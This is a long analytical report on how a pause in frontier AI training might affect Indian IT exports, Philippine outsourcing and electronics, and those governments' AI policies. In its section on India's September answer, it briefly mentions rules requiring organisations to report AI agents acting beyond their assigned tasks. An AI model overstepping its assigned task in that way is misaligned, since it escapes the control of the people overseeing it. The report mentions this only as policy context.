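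The same bulletin notes that major central banks have raised interest rates or otherwise tightened policy together over the past three months. The tightening came too late to affect hiring in FY26 but could reduce orders in 2027. If exports weaken then, the newest AI models may not be the only cause.

Visa policy explains little of the change in India's labour market. Visa restrictions make it harder to send Indian engineers to work at American clients' offices. Earnings from work at clients' offices fell from $19 billion to $18.4 billion in FY26, but the Reserve Bank did not link the fall to visas, according to Free Press Journal's *US Accounts For Over Half Of India’s Software Exports In FY26*. Total software exports to the United States rose by 11%. Visa limits could even increase hiring in India if they lead clients to have more of the work done there.

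### Why the totals cannot settle the question

India's exports could be growing even while AI takes a good deal of work from its firms. Revenue from IT services rose from $131.3 billion to $147 billion in FY26. Clients may have paid the same as before for existing work and ordered $15.7 billion more. But the total would also fit a 5% cut in the price of existing work because of AI, or $6.6 billion, along with $22.3 billion of new orders.

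Large firms' accounts suggest that something like the second case is happening, at least to them. Singh reports that AI-related work brings TCS about $3 billion a year, or 10% of its revenue. TCS was among the firms growing by only about 1–3% this spring. If most of the $3 billion is new since the previous year, TCS's revenue from other work must have fallen. But some of the $3 billion may come from existing work relabelled as AI, so the fall could be much smaller.

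Slow hiring is just as ambiguous, because people are less willing to quit in a weak job market, which leaves firms with fewer jobs to fill. If 15,000 people leave a firm of 100,000 each year, it has to hire 15,000 to stay the same size. If only 10,000 leave, it hires 10,000, so recruitment falls by a third although AI has not replaced anyone.

Prices for the same work before and after a client adopts AI are better evidence than either total. Nomura's figures on renewal discounts before and after AI come closest to this comparison, but they need to be adjusted for the rupee's exchange rate and for competition among suppliers. They also don't show how much of the saving required the newest models.

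The export survey also ends in March 2026, three months before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and many clients have not renewed their contracts since then. The next annual survey, expected in late 2027, will be the first to cover most of a year with models that strong on sale.

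## What slower progress would cost the same countries elsewhere

Software exports are equivalent to about 5% of GDP in India, and outsourcing to about 7% in the Philippines. A pause could protect both industries and still leave the two countries poorer if it held back farms, clinics and small firms at home, or cut demand for Philippine electronics exports.

### Farms, clinics and schools

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* makes the main case for using AI within developing countries' own economies. These countries have too few doctors, farm advisers and experienced teachers, and training more can take generations. AI could give less specialised workers some of the same expertise. The World Bank advises these countries to adopt existing AI tools, then adapt them to local languages and conditions, and only later try to advance the frontier. According to the World Bank's summary,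 its chief economist, Indermit Gill, says they do not need "large models or big data centers" to benefit. If he is right, they would lose little of this domestic benefit under a pause.

Some of the best examples come from India. In the state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms and others to save as much as $560 each. Cough Against TB, a tool that analyses the sound of a cough, correctly flagged nine in ten people who needed a tuberculosis test. IANS's *India reaps AI gains but job risks loom* (2026) reports that in a government assessment in Maharashtra, software read chest X-rays for tuberculosis more accurately than radiologists, and at a lower cost.

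These tools use predictive AI, which estimates things like next month's rain or a patient's risk of disease. Developers can improve it with local data and modest computing power, so a pause on frontier training would barely affect it. Chatbots are closer to the frontier, but they don't always need the newest model either. In Ghana, pupils who used a text-message mathematics tutor for two half-hour sessions a week gained nearly a year's worth of learning in eight months, at a cost of about $5 per pupil.

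The evidence is still thin, though. The World Bank finds that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Some tools have also done badly outside the places where they were built. One in Nigeria recommended too many laboratory tests because it was based on medical practice in rich countries. In *The AI challenge*, an opinion piece in the Indian Express, two World Bank officials argue that India already has plenty of AI pilot projects and that the question is whether millions of people will adopt the tools.

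### Small firms and low paid use

Indian businesses have only begun to use existing AI. *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* (Basu, 2026) reports a World Bank survey in which 23.4% of Indian firms used AI, compared with 42.7% of American firms. Only 3.5% of Indian firms paid for it, compared with 23.1% of American firms. If every paying firm also used AI, about 85% of the Indian users relied on free tools.

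A survey by the consultancy Deloitte had very different results from the World Bank's. In *Indian enterprises lead global peers in at-scale AI adoption across most functions* (2026), 40% of Indian respondents reported significant or full use of AI, compared with about 28% worldwide. Both surveys could be right, because Deloitte surveyed enterprises, which are probably larger on average than the firms in the World Bank's survey.

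Even if the share of Indian firms paying for AI doubled every year, it would take nearly three years to reach the present American level. A two-year pause would end before then, and firms could keep adopting tools already on sale throughout it. A deployment limit that took those tools away from foreign users would do much more damage than the pause.

Better models might still help some firms that current models don't. In Kenya, an AI assistant on WhatsApp gave small business owners advice on stock, customers and marketing, but only businesses that were already doing well benefited. The owners of weaker businesses were worse at choosing which advice to follow. A future model might choose for them, though it could not provide the cash or customers they lacked.

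In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth during the 2020s from 4.1% to 4.9% a year in developing countries and from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies. The Bank attributes about two-thirds of the gap in expected productivity gains to wider adoption in rich countries. Poorer countries could therefore gain a good deal by adopting existing tools faster, with or without a pause.

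### New work for exporters

AI also creates work that India and the Philippines could sell abroad. Data services include labelling images and writing or grading the examples that models learn from. Model evaluators test what a model can do and how it fails. AI operations staff watch deployed systems and fix their mistakes, and auditors check whether a company follows its own safety rules.

A pause would reduce demand for data to train new frontier models, but companies would still need people to run and monitor the existing ones. Demand for evaluation could fall under a complete halt, which would leave fewer new models to test, or rise under conditional pacing, which would require more tests before each step. Some of that testing might not go to workers in Manila or Bengaluru, because evaluators inside American laboratories would handle closely guarded models.

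Trade statistics do not separate AI-related work from other computer and business services, so its value is unknown. Job advertisements provide a rough guide. The World Bank finds that India leads middle-income countries in the share of advertised jobs that ask for AI skills. But in early 2025 that share was more than five times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones. Software developers, systems analysts and web developers accounted for 40% of the jobs asking for AI skills in low- and middle-income countries in 2024, so much of the demand is for the kinds of workers outsourcing firms already employ.

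The World Bank also examined about 3,600 AI start-ups in developing countries. About 72% adapt existing technology for other businesses, and fewer than 1% try to advance AI itself. Most of them could keep working through a pause, although some may be waiting for models that make fewer mistakes.

So far, there is more evidence of job losses than of new jobs. Generative AI has cut monthly job listings in South Asia by about 20% in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, but that is one company's figure, and other studies have found that AI increases outsourcing or has no measurable effect on it.

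The new work would have to grow quickly to replace the work lost to AI. If the Philippine industry lost a net 3.25% of its revenue a year, the midpoint of Kotak's forecast for India, it would need $1.3 billion of new work each year to stay the same size. At the industry's current revenue per job, that is about 61,000 jobs.

### Electronics from the Philippines

The Philippines sells far more electronics than call-centre work, at least before subtracting the cost of imported parts. Electronics brought in $6.92 billion in September 2026, or 70.1% of the country's goods exports (Daily Tribune, *Philippine trade hits record $24.9B in September*, 2026). In October they brought in $7.4 billion, $3.21 billion more than a year earlier (Daily Tribune, *PH exports hit record $10.57B in October*, 2026). The outsourcing industry earns about $3.4 billion a month.

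But factories import many of the parts they assemble. The Philippines imported $5.8 billion of electronics in September, so its electronics exports exceeded imports by only $1.12 billion, or 16% of electronics exports. This only roughly measures how much of its export earnings the country keeps, because some of the imports are phones and computers that Filipinos buy for themselves. Electronics were again the largest import and export in October, when the goods trade deficit reached a record $6.9 billion, according to Interaksyon's *Philippines' trade deficit widens to a record $6.9 billion in October* (2026).

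AI explains part of the boom. Newsbytes.PH's *AI chip demand drives PH exports to record $8.8 billion* (2026) attributes June's record to chips for AI, connected devices and very large data centres. The Philippines makes power devices and controllers that support AI equipment, the head of the industry association SEIPI told Cruz (2026) in *Philippine semiconductor exports may reach $50B this year*. It makes no AI chips itself. Most of its chip exports are older designs, according to analysts cited by Chan (2026) in *Tech-driven exports expected to boost Asia-Pacific growth*.

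Toshiba is expanding its Philippine production of hard disk drives for data centres, which should create about 3,000 jobs, according to SunStar's *Electronics drive PH exports to record highs* (2026). These drives are as useful for serving customers as for training new models, so a pause would not necessarily reduce demand for them.

A pause could cut orders for computing hardware by a larger percentage than training's share of computing power. Suppose a cloud company owns 100 units of computing power and plans to own 150 next year, 30 of them for training frontier models. If a pause removes the need for those 30, the company needs 120 units and orders 20 instead of 50. Training was 20% of the planned total, but orders fall by 60%. They would fall less if customers' use of existing models grew quickly, or if the company expected training to resume soon.

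If half of October's $3.21 billion increase came from AI data centres, a 60% fall in those orders would cut Philippine exports by about $11.6 billion a year. About 16% of that is left after subtracting imported electronics, so the country would lose about $1.9 billion. A 10% fall in orders would cost it about $0.3 billion. Under the assumptions in the first row of the earlier table for India, a two-year pause would leave Philippine outsourcing revenue about $1.3 billion a year higher. Lost electronics sales could therefore cancel anywhere from about a quarter of that gain to all of it.

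The Philippine government's plans would give the country more to lose from slower AI progress. Hilotin's *Philippines’ AI hub push faces skills, power generation and jobs test* describes a proposed centre for AI, chips and minerals north of Manila that could attract $40–70 billion over 30 years and create 130,000–190,000 direct jobs. These figures are projections, and the project is still being planned. The plan does not include very large data centres, so the jobs would depend mostly on manufacturing.

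India has more to lose from a slowdown in data-centre investment. The World Bank ranks it among the top ten countries for new foreign investment in data centres. These centres bring in foreign money, but the number of jobs they create is disputed.

### Models built in India

The IndiaAI Mission is a government programme that supports Indian AI models and pays for data, training and shared computing. Kumari's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* reports that the mission has selected 20 proposals for models, including one with 105 billion parameters from the start-up Sarvam. By July 2026, the government had approved 237 projects and allocated 9.3 million hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train AI. That allocation was still small compared with the capacity of the country's public computing infrastructure. KPMG's *Artificial intelligence for Bharat*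 (2026) counts 38,000 GPUs there, which could supply those hours in about ten days of continuous use.

A pause that applied only to models more capable than any that exist would allow all of this work to continue. Indian developers could keep training models while the leading developers were paused, which would give India time to catch up. Kumari suggests that India could use a slowdown to expand its computing power and build models for its own needs. Chinese and European developers would have the same opportunity, and India would still need foreign chips.

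A fixed limit on computing could apply to larger Indian models. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If each GPU performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, all 9.3 million GPU-hours would supply about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Many projects share those hours, so no single one is likely to reach the Act's threshold.

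Sarvam also plans a model with a trillion parameters, and whether it crossed that limit would depend on its design. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for every active parameter and every token of text:

operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, twelve times the limit, if the model used every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. If this one used 50 billion, training would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the limit.

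A limit enforced by restricting chip sales could affect India even if none of its models came near the frontier. India would then have to keep relying on foreign models while losing the means to build its own. The World Bank finds that developers have openly released a falling share of notable new models since 2020, which makes that reliance riskier.

### When the same models help at home and hurt exports

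People who think a pause would help exporting countries often say it would do little harm at home because present models are good enough for most uses there. If so, present models may also be good enough to keep replacing exported work, in which case a pause would protect few export jobs. If only future models threaten exports, a pause would protect those exports but would probably delay some gains at home.

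The earlier formula can include both sides. Let x be exports as a share of GDP and d the net percentage of export revenue lost each year. As before, s is the share of the loss that depends on future models, and for simplicity the same share of new AI export work depends on them. Let h be the percentage points that AI adds to growth at home each year, and v the share of that gain that depends on future models. A pause then changes GDP growth by about:

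s·x·d − v·h

This treats all export revenue as national income, which slightly favours a pause. For India, x is 5.2% and d is 3.25%, so x·d is about 0.17 percentage points. If s and v are equal, a pause raises growth only if AI adds less than 0.17 points a year at home. For the Philippines, where outsourcing is 7.4% of GDP, the same d gives 0.24 points. In the World Bank's optimistic scenario, AI adds 0.8 points a year across developing countries, so a pause would lower growth overall in both countries.

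### Where the two sides differ

But v is probably smaller than s, because governments in poorer countries mostly use predictive AI, while exporters compete with coding agents and chatbots, whose abilities depend much more on new frontier models. This strengthens the case for a pause.

Slow adoption at home has the same effect. If foreign clients get a fifth of the available savings each year, and Indian farms and firms get only a tenth, the earlier model of delayed savings gives an s of 28% and a v of about 15%. The break-even h then rises to about 0.33 points for India and 0.46 for the Philippines. AI might well add less than these amounts at home while so few firms pay for it.

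Present models already work well in English, the language of most Indian and Philippine exports, so exporters would keep losing work to them during a pause. A farmer who cannot read needs a system that understands her speech in her own language. Existing models may be too unreliable for that, in which case a pause would delay the better ones that could help her. Developers could still improve performance in local languages during a pause by training smaller models on recordings of local speech.

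Economic growth is also an incomplete measure of a pause's effects. A tuberculosis test that saves a life may add little to GDP, and the same income can help a poor farmer more than the owner of an IT firm. A pause could raise total income and still leave people outside the export industries worse off. It could also lower total income slightly but give young graduates time to find other work.

### Who gains and who loses

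The table shows the likely effect of a two-year global pause that leaves existing models in use. Nobody has measured the effect of such a pause, so the last column shows whether each entry is backed by a measured number, an estimate or projection, or no useful figure.

| Country | Group | Likely effect of a pause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Junior staff at IT exporters | Gain if it delays cuts in hiring | Estimated: AI reduced listings for the most replaceable South Asian office jobs by about 20% |
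| India | Owners of IT exporters | Gain if prices fall more slowly | Estimated: net revenue loss of 3–3.5% a year without a slowdown |
| India | Farmers who use AI forecasts | Little change | Measured: savings of up to $560 each in Telangana |
| India | People screened for tuberculosis | Little change | Measured: one tool flagged nine in ten who needed a test |
| India | Firms that pay for AI | Lose access to better models for a time | Measured: 3.5% of firms |
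| India | Developers of Indian models | Gain or lose, depending on the threshold | Unknown |
| Philippines | Call-centre and back-office staff | Gain if future models are the main threat | Measured: 1.68 million workers; their gain is unknown |
| Philippines | Electronics workers | Lose if data-centre orders fall | Estimated: about 3 million direct and indirect jobs, according to SEIPI's president in Hilotin, in *Philippines eyes $100 billion electronics exports* |
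| Philippines | Future workers at the planned AI and chip centre | Lose if investors delay | Estimated: 130,000–190,000 direct jobs |
| Philippines | Patients, pupils and small firms | Lose if they need better models | Unknown |
| Both | Workers who label data for new frontier models | Lose | Unknown |
| Both | Evaluators and auditors | Gain if the rules require more testing | Unknown |

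## What the governments of India and the Philippines have said about limits

Junior programmers in India and call-centre agents in the Philippines might gain from a pause, but neither country's government appears to have called for one. Indian officials have ruled out slowing India's own research and are drafting rules that may cover the most powerful models. Philippine officials have focused on attracting AI investment and helping more firms use AI.

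### India's answer in September

India made its clearest statement on 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei's first essay. According to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), a reporter asked whether India was considering slowing the pace of AI, and IT ministry officials replied that "there is no reason we should pause any of our research." Their reason was that India does not work at the frontier.

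The officials, who spoke anonymously, were describing India's own plans. They added that the concern was about new frontier models, which companies elsewhere build, but they did not say whether India would support a limit on those companies. They could have given the same answer whether India welcomed a pause by those companies, opposed one or had no view.

The officials did not dismiss the safety concerns. Indian rules already require organisations to report cyber incidents, and the officials said this includes cases where AI agents act beyond their assigned tasks. The ministry was tightening the rules on what the reports must contain and how soon organisations must file them.

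The answer fits the priorities India showed in February, when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The series began in Britain in 2023 with a meeting about the dangers of frontier AI. CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’* describes a large exhibition in New Delhi that featured farm robots, drones, diagnostic tools, and uses of AI in classrooms and public services.

### A planned law for powerful models

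The government changed its position on regulation within weeks of that answer. Its November 2025 guidelines had recommended amending existing laws, and a month later the IT ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said the government planned no separate AI law. But on 23 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the risks had "crossed a threshold" and India needed a separate AI law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*.

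Vaishnaw wants people to keep control of AI models and agents, with some way to stop a system that goes out of control. That would mean shutting down a system already in use, which is different from halting the training of better ones. He also said that concern for human safety should moderate the race to innovate. This is closer to pacing, but he did not propose a limit on speed.

By mid-November, the draft law was nearly finished, according to unnamed sources in NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch*. The government was considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. It planned to publish a consultation paper in December at the earliest, although on 8 October Vaishnaw had promised one within a month. The public might then have 60 days to comment.

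A test before launch would be a deployment limit, and it could hurt Indian exporters if it applied only in India. Suppose an American company released a new coding model in March and the Indian test took two months. A supplier in Poland could use the model on a client's contract from March, while its rival in Pune would have to wait until May. India could avoid this by accepting the results of foreign tests or by exempting work for foreign clients.

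India may also lack the staff and equipment to test frontier models quickly. Mint's *AI governance* (2026) reports that, a year after the guidelines, the government was still working to get its AI Safety Institute running.

Some Indian officials worry about regulating too broadly. One told Hindustan Times (*As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*) that strict rules from the IT ministry would affect every industry, while the regulators of banks and stock markets could be stricter where the risks are greater. That approach would mostly govern how Indian companies use AI.

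A former junior IT minister, who now leads the national ruling party's Kerala branch, has responded more directly to Amodei's proposal. In an article giving his personal views (Asianet Newsable, 2026), he argues that competition, the money at stake and China would make a voluntary slowdown hard to sustain, and that governments should speed up regulation instead. He wants an Indian authority that can audit AI systems, force companies to disclose information and impose restrictions. Such an authority could in principle block a dangerous model's release in India.

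### What Philippine officials have said

President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed Executive Order 131 on 12 November 2026. The order adopts a national framework for governing AI and creates a council to carry it out, according to SunStar's *Marcos signs EO for AI Governance Framework* (2026). The president's executive secretary chairs the council, which includes the departments of finance, trade and labour. Its tasks include AI research, workforce training, digital infrastructure and investment.

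The Philippine framework calls for stricter oversight of riskier uses of AI, according to Head Topics' *Philippines Creates National AI Council to Drive Investments and Governance*. The National AI Council will also recommend ways to protect workers from disruption from automation. It could therefore propose limits on deploying AI to protect call-centre jobs, but a Philippine rule would not bind an American bank that moved its calls to an AI system in the United States.

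The Philippine labour secretary, Francis Tolentino, has acknowledged that automation could eliminate jobs. In a speech on 23 November, he asked employers to work out which jobs new technology would affect and which skills their staff would need, according to Daily Tribune's *DOLE urges employers to prepare workers for AI-driven job changes* (2026). He did not suggest that developers slow the change down.

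Economic ministers from the 11 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed a digital economy agreement in Manila on 14 November. *Asean signs digital economy pact as PH pushes responsible AI adoption* (Silvestre, 2026) describes it as a legally binding agreement on matters such as online trade, payments, data flows and cybersecurity. It could help Filipino freelancers find customers elsewhere in the region, making them slightly less dependent on American ones. The Philippine finance secretary, Frederick Go, called for responsible use of AI to support jobs and business growth.

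ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration that promotes affordable AI tools for small businesses. The Philippine technology secretary, Robert Joseph de Claro, listed cost, limited digital skills and poor internet access as the barriers to remove, according to the Daily Tribune's *DICT pushes wider AI adoption among MSMEs* (2026).

Marcos has been the most emphatic. In Shenzhen on 20 November, he said that AI was here to stay whether people liked it or not, and that the Philippines would have no hope if it failed to invest (Santos, 2026, *Marcos questions protests against Pax Silica, says 'AI is here to stay'*). *Marcos Defends Pax Silica Initiative Amid Protests Over Tarlac AI Hub* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that he also wants Southeast Asian countries to help decide the direction of AI development instead of being only customers. A country with that influence could ask for slower progress, but Marcos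 was arguing for investment.

Ferdinand Hernandez, a senior deputy speaker of the House of Representatives, sounded more worried. According to Daily Tribune's *Hernandez*, he called AI a "growing threat" and asked other Southeast Asian parliaments to share what had worked for them. He also described the worry as a fear of the unknown and said the parliaments' resolutions would follow what ASEAN's leaders decided. He did not mention outsourcing jobs.

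None of these Philippine statements takes a position on pausing or pacing frontier AI.

### Whether the Philippines has joined Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs that AI depends on. Reports conflict on whether the Philippines belongs to it. The Daily Tribune's *JAZA presses Philippines to catch up in AI race* (2026) says the country is still seeking to take part and that its signing was postponed.

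The Philippines has already joined the Pax Silica initiative. The Philippine Embassy in Washington announced this in April in *Philippines Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026), and *Marcos*, a state news agency story published by SunStar, calls the country the 13th signatory.

The confusion comes from a separate agreement on a 1,600-hectare industrial zone north of Manila, which the two governments have not yet signed. Marcos was referring to this agreement when he told reporters there was no deal yet. In November, trade undersecretary Ceferino Rodolfo still hoped to sign it by the end of 2026, according to Head Topics' *Philippines says Pax Silica deal not to be signed at ASEAN Summit* (2026).

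Membership in Pax Silica commits the Philippines to little. The Lowy Institute's *The Philippines has a golden chance to get Pax Silica right* describes the group's founding declaration as two non-binding pages with no means of enforcement. India is also a member, according to Inquirer's *US, PH eye Luzon ‘economic security zone’*.

A second declaration is more directly relevant to limits. In June, 35 countries signed a statement on AI under Pax Silica, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as committing signatories to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Membership of Pax Silica does not prove that a country signed this statement. A government that did sign would find it awkward to call for limits on frontier AI a few months later.

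### The analysts' case against slowing adoption

Ravi Venkatesan, founder of the Indian research group Institute for Human Flourishing, told CNA that slowing adoption is "neither feasible nor desirable" for India. He argues that foreign companies would keep selling AI services to Indian customers, so a slowdown in India would only stop Indian firms and workers from sharing the gains, and small and informal businesses would lose the most. He thinks the danger for most of the workforce is that AI spreads too slowly.

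Achyuta Ghosh of the advisory firm HFS Research makes a similar argument about exporters. He says they could lose work to rivals that automate faster, as in the earlier example of competing bids, or to software that clients buy to replace the service.

Both arguments are convincing against an Indian rule that restricts the use of AI in India. They are much weaker against a global pause in frontier training, which would treat all suppliers alike and leave existing tools on sale. Venkatesan also points out that India imports its frontier AI, so a pause would delay its access to better models, which is a real harm but a different one from the harm he warns about.

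The same analysts worry about young workers. Ghosh says AI-heavy projects now use smaller teams, and that companies talk about retraining while they quietly shrink by replacing fewer of the people who leave.

Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the training firm AI&Beyond, wants apprenticeships, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and incentives for companies to preserve paid junior posts. He would also slow AI in areas such as hiring, credit and healthcare, where mistakes can do permanent harm. Those limits would protect Indian patients and borrowers, but they would do little for a software tester whose American client needs fewer testers.

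### A small gain and little influence

The simplest explanation for the governments' silence is that a pause would earn them too little to be a priority. In the earlier example, where half the losses and half the new work depend on future models, a two-year pause brings India $10.6 billion of extra export revenue, or about 0.13% of GDP a year. Under less favourable assumptions, India loses money.

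But this explanation assumes that officials have some idea how large the gain from a pause would be. Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India, a think tank, told CNA that India's main labour survey cannot show how AI is changing particular occupations. Ghosh says that the government and industry put far more effort into computing power and training announcements than into measuring what happens to jobs. Officials may therefore be silent because they do not know how much a pause would help, in which case better data could change their position.

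A pause would also protect Indian exports whether or not India had asked for it, so India could free ride, benefiting from a pause without working for one. But free riding works only if others are likely to act, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow down. A government that badly wanted a pause would therefore have to help bring one about.

India may have too little influence for supporting a pause to be worthwhile. If its support raised the chance of a two-year global pause by one percentage point, the expected gain would be 1% of $10.6 billion, or $106 million. The United States buys more than half of India's software exports, at least $110 billion a year. If India's support annoyed the US government and India lost 0.1% of those sales for one year as a result, the loss would be about as large as the expected gain.

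The one-point and 0.1% figures are invented, and the calculation counts only export revenue. A government that feared losing control of AI would have a much stronger reason to support a pause. Indian ministers say they take safety seriously, and their concern has so far led them towards rules on reporting, testing and control.

### Dependence on the United States

Besides export sales, both countries have ties to the United States to protect. The Philippine government wants American help with its industrial zone. Indian firms need American AI models, and the US Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in mid-2026 showed how quickly the US government can cut off foreign access to them. Trump opposes a slowdown, so supporting one would carry some risk for either country.

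Yet India is pursuing some policies that might irritate American companies. Its planned safety requirements would apply mostly to American models, because India has no frontier models of its own. Krishnan has warned that using proprietary models risks sending Indian data abroad, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. Partly for this reason, the government is turning towards open-weight models. Fear of Washington could still explain India's silence on a pause, because Trump has opposed a slowdown so publicly, but it clearly does not determine all of India's AI policy.

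This explanation fits the Philippines better, because the country is a close American ally with a large project awaiting signature. But even there, Marcos's argument that AI will dominate the economy of the next few years is enough to explain why he wants the investment.

### Catching up

Vaishnaw describes India as one of the world's top three or four AI ecosystems. A government with that ambition should be more willing to support a pause that binds only the leaders in AI, because it would have time to catch up, though it would naturally refuse to slow its own research. Kumari adds that India could use that time to strengthen its security systems.

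Indian officials might still object if they expected the limit to reach them later. Vaishnaw wants countries to agree on principles for AI as they did for the nuclear industry. The best-known nuclear agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states and requires its other members not to acquire such weapons. India has never signed it. A permanent ceiling on AI capabilities, set while American companies were ahead, could look to them like a similar bargain. The former minister's article mentions a related suspicion, voiced by the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, that a market leader that calls for a slowdown is also protecting its lead.

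India would therefore have more reason to accept a temporary halt for the leading companies than a fixed limit for everyone. Because it relies on imported chips, it would also care how other countries enforced the limit.

Philippine officials hope to catch up in a different way, by attracting factories and helping small firms use AI. A government that sees low adoption as its main problem may pay little attention to the debate about frontier AI. Singh says that the countries and companies building the most powerful models have largely shaped that debate, while India and much of the developing world are more concerned with using AI in farming, schools and public services.

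### Why workers who lose from AI may not resist it

A common theory in political economy is that people who lose from a new technology try to block it, so one might expect strong opposition in countries that export office work. But the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that losing income is not enough, and that the main obstacle is powerful groups who fear that a technology will cost them political power. Mancur Olson argued in his work on collective action that people organise more easily when the group is small and each member has a lot to lose. They also need to know that they are losing, and to have something they can block.

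India's software workers meet few of these conditions. A graduate who never gets a job offer cannot tell whether AI was the reason, and she has no colleagues to organise with. Singh expects the first sign of disruption to be fewer openings for young people, before any large layoffs. The owners of IT firms have more political influence, but they can protect their profits by hiring less. Indian agencies also have no power to stop a training run in California.

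Resistance seems more likely in the Philippines, where outsourcing employs about 4% of workers, many of them in the capital region. But the Filipinos who demonstrated against Pax Silica in November were mainly worried about land and water. Docot (2026) writes in *Marcos* that they feared the industrial zone would displace farmers and the Aeta, an indigenous people. Human Rights Watch estimated that about 6,000 people joined the Manila demonstrations and that police detained at least 245.

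Those communities can see which land is at stake, and their own government can cancel the project. Call-centre agents do not know how much they might lose or when, and foreign companies build the models that threaten their jobs. The government has already tried to reassure the protesters by saying that the zone will have no data centres and will avoid land that farmers and indigenous people use. This is only one case, but it suggests that a visible local threat can get a political response sooner than a larger threat to jobs.

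### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The governments would be silent under nearly all of these explanations, so official statements alone cannot show which is right. The table lists events that would help distinguish them.

| What might happen | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| An internal estimate shows that officials expected little or no export gain from a pause | The gain is too small |
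| A government stays out of negotiations, then readily accepts a pause that others have arranged | Free riding |
| A government backs pacing soon after Washington does, with no new evidence about jobs | Dependence on the United States |
| India accepts a temporary halt for the leaders but rejects a permanent ceiling | Hope of catching up |
| Officials support a pause once its sponsors guarantee access to existing models | Fear of too little adoption |
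| Large call-centre layoffs lead the Philippine government to ask for limits | Workers had not yet seen enough of a threat to organise |

Some of these events fit more than one explanation. A government might follow Washington, for example, because American support made a pause more likely and so more worth asking for. Private records of why officials changed their minds would be better evidence than when they did.

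Comparisons with other exporters would also help test explanations for government silence. Morocco's call centres mainly serve France, so the trade gives it less reason to worry about offending the US government. If Morocco's government were just as silent as the Philippine one, dependence on American customers would be a weaker explanation. Jamaica sells to North America but has no plan to build frontier models, so its silence could not come from a hope of catching up.

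India's consultation paper could provide evidence sooner. Applying the most demanding rules only when a company sells a model in India would fit the ministry's existing focus on safety for Indian users. A call in the paper for international limits on training would go well beyond India's September answer. An estimate of the effect on IT exports would show that the ministry had at least considered what slower progress would be worth to the industry.

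## What outsourcing companies, workers and the public want

Outsourcing companies mostly want to adopt AI faster, because their clients expect it. The Philippine workers who have protested about AI want secure jobs, and help if they lose them. Neither group needs a halt to frontier training to get what it wants.

### Why companies want more AI

By September 2026, the Philippine association IBPAP had released a voluntary framework for the ethical use of AI. It covers governance, data protection, incident response and moving workers to other roles, according to the Daily Tribune. "Responsible AI should not slow innovation," said Celeste Ilagan, the association's incoming chief executive, who presented the framework as a way to adopt AI and keep clients' trust. She was talking about how outsourcing firms use AI, not replying to Amodei.

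IBPAP also trains workers in partnership with two government agencies. The programme has reached 25,500 people at 24 companies, or about 1.3% of the industry's workforce.

In India, clients are pushing suppliers to automate. Achyuta Ghosh of HFS Research told CNA that clients already expect faster work at lower cost and increasingly want contracts that pay for outcomes instead of labour, which gives suppliers another reason to use AI. Ghosh sees the same pressure at global capability centres (multinationals' own offices in India), which now prefer smaller teams and more experienced people. Graduates whom TCS no longer hires therefore cannot count on finding work at these centres.

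### How much deflation executives still expect

A pause could be worth more to a company that expects more AI deflation still to come. Indian executives disagree widely about how much is left. Mint's *Is the worst of AI deflation over?* compares what four large exporters said when they announced their results in October 2026. HCLTech's chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, thinks the industry is in "the early phases of deflation". TCS's chief executive, K. Krithivasan, indicated that nearly half of the effect had already happened. Tech Mahindra called the idea "way overdone", saying that clients demanded productivity gains long before AI.

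On these views, HCLTech should be the most interested in a pause, but a pause could also slow the growth of its revenue from advanced AI work, which reached $219 million in the quarter, up 28% from the previous one.

Wipro expects a turning point within a few quarters. Its chief financial officer, Aparna Iyer, said that contracts last two to two and a half years on average and that the round of price cuts began at least two years ago. If every contract lasted two and a half years and expiry dates were spread evenly, about 80% would have come up for renewal by now. They will all come up again, and Keith Bachman, an analyst at BMO Capital Markets, expects clients to ask for larger savings as models improve. A pause would therefore help Wipro mainly in the second round of renewals.

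Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, argued in February in Mint's *IT honchos dismiss AI fears ahead of annual industry gala* that AI is already far ahead of what large companies can deploy, so a better model changes nothing until they catch up. If he is right, both the losses and the new work depend mostly on existing models, and a pause would probably make little difference to either. Infosys has a commercial interest in this view because it sells help with deployment.

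### Nasscom's optimism

Nasscom and the largest Indian exporters do not appear to have responded publicly to the September calls to slow AI development. Nasscom's statements from earlier in the year suggest it would be unenthusiastic about them.

In February, Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, compared AI with standard business software from companies such as Oracle and SAP. In Shinde (2026), *AI can't copy deep enterprise context*, he said that demand for firms that could install and connect that software grew fivefold, although people had expected it to make IT services firms redundant. He admitted that the comparison is imperfect because AI can write code itself.

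Srikanth Velamakanni, who became Nasscom's chair in April, argues that when AI cuts a job from 100 hours to 10, clients can afford much more work. In Shinde (2026), *AI is a massive opportunity, says Nasscom's chair Srikanth Velamakanni*, he also says the fall in entry-level hiring is temporary because companies will eventually need new juniors. Even if he is right about the industry, that may be little help to someone who graduated in 2026.

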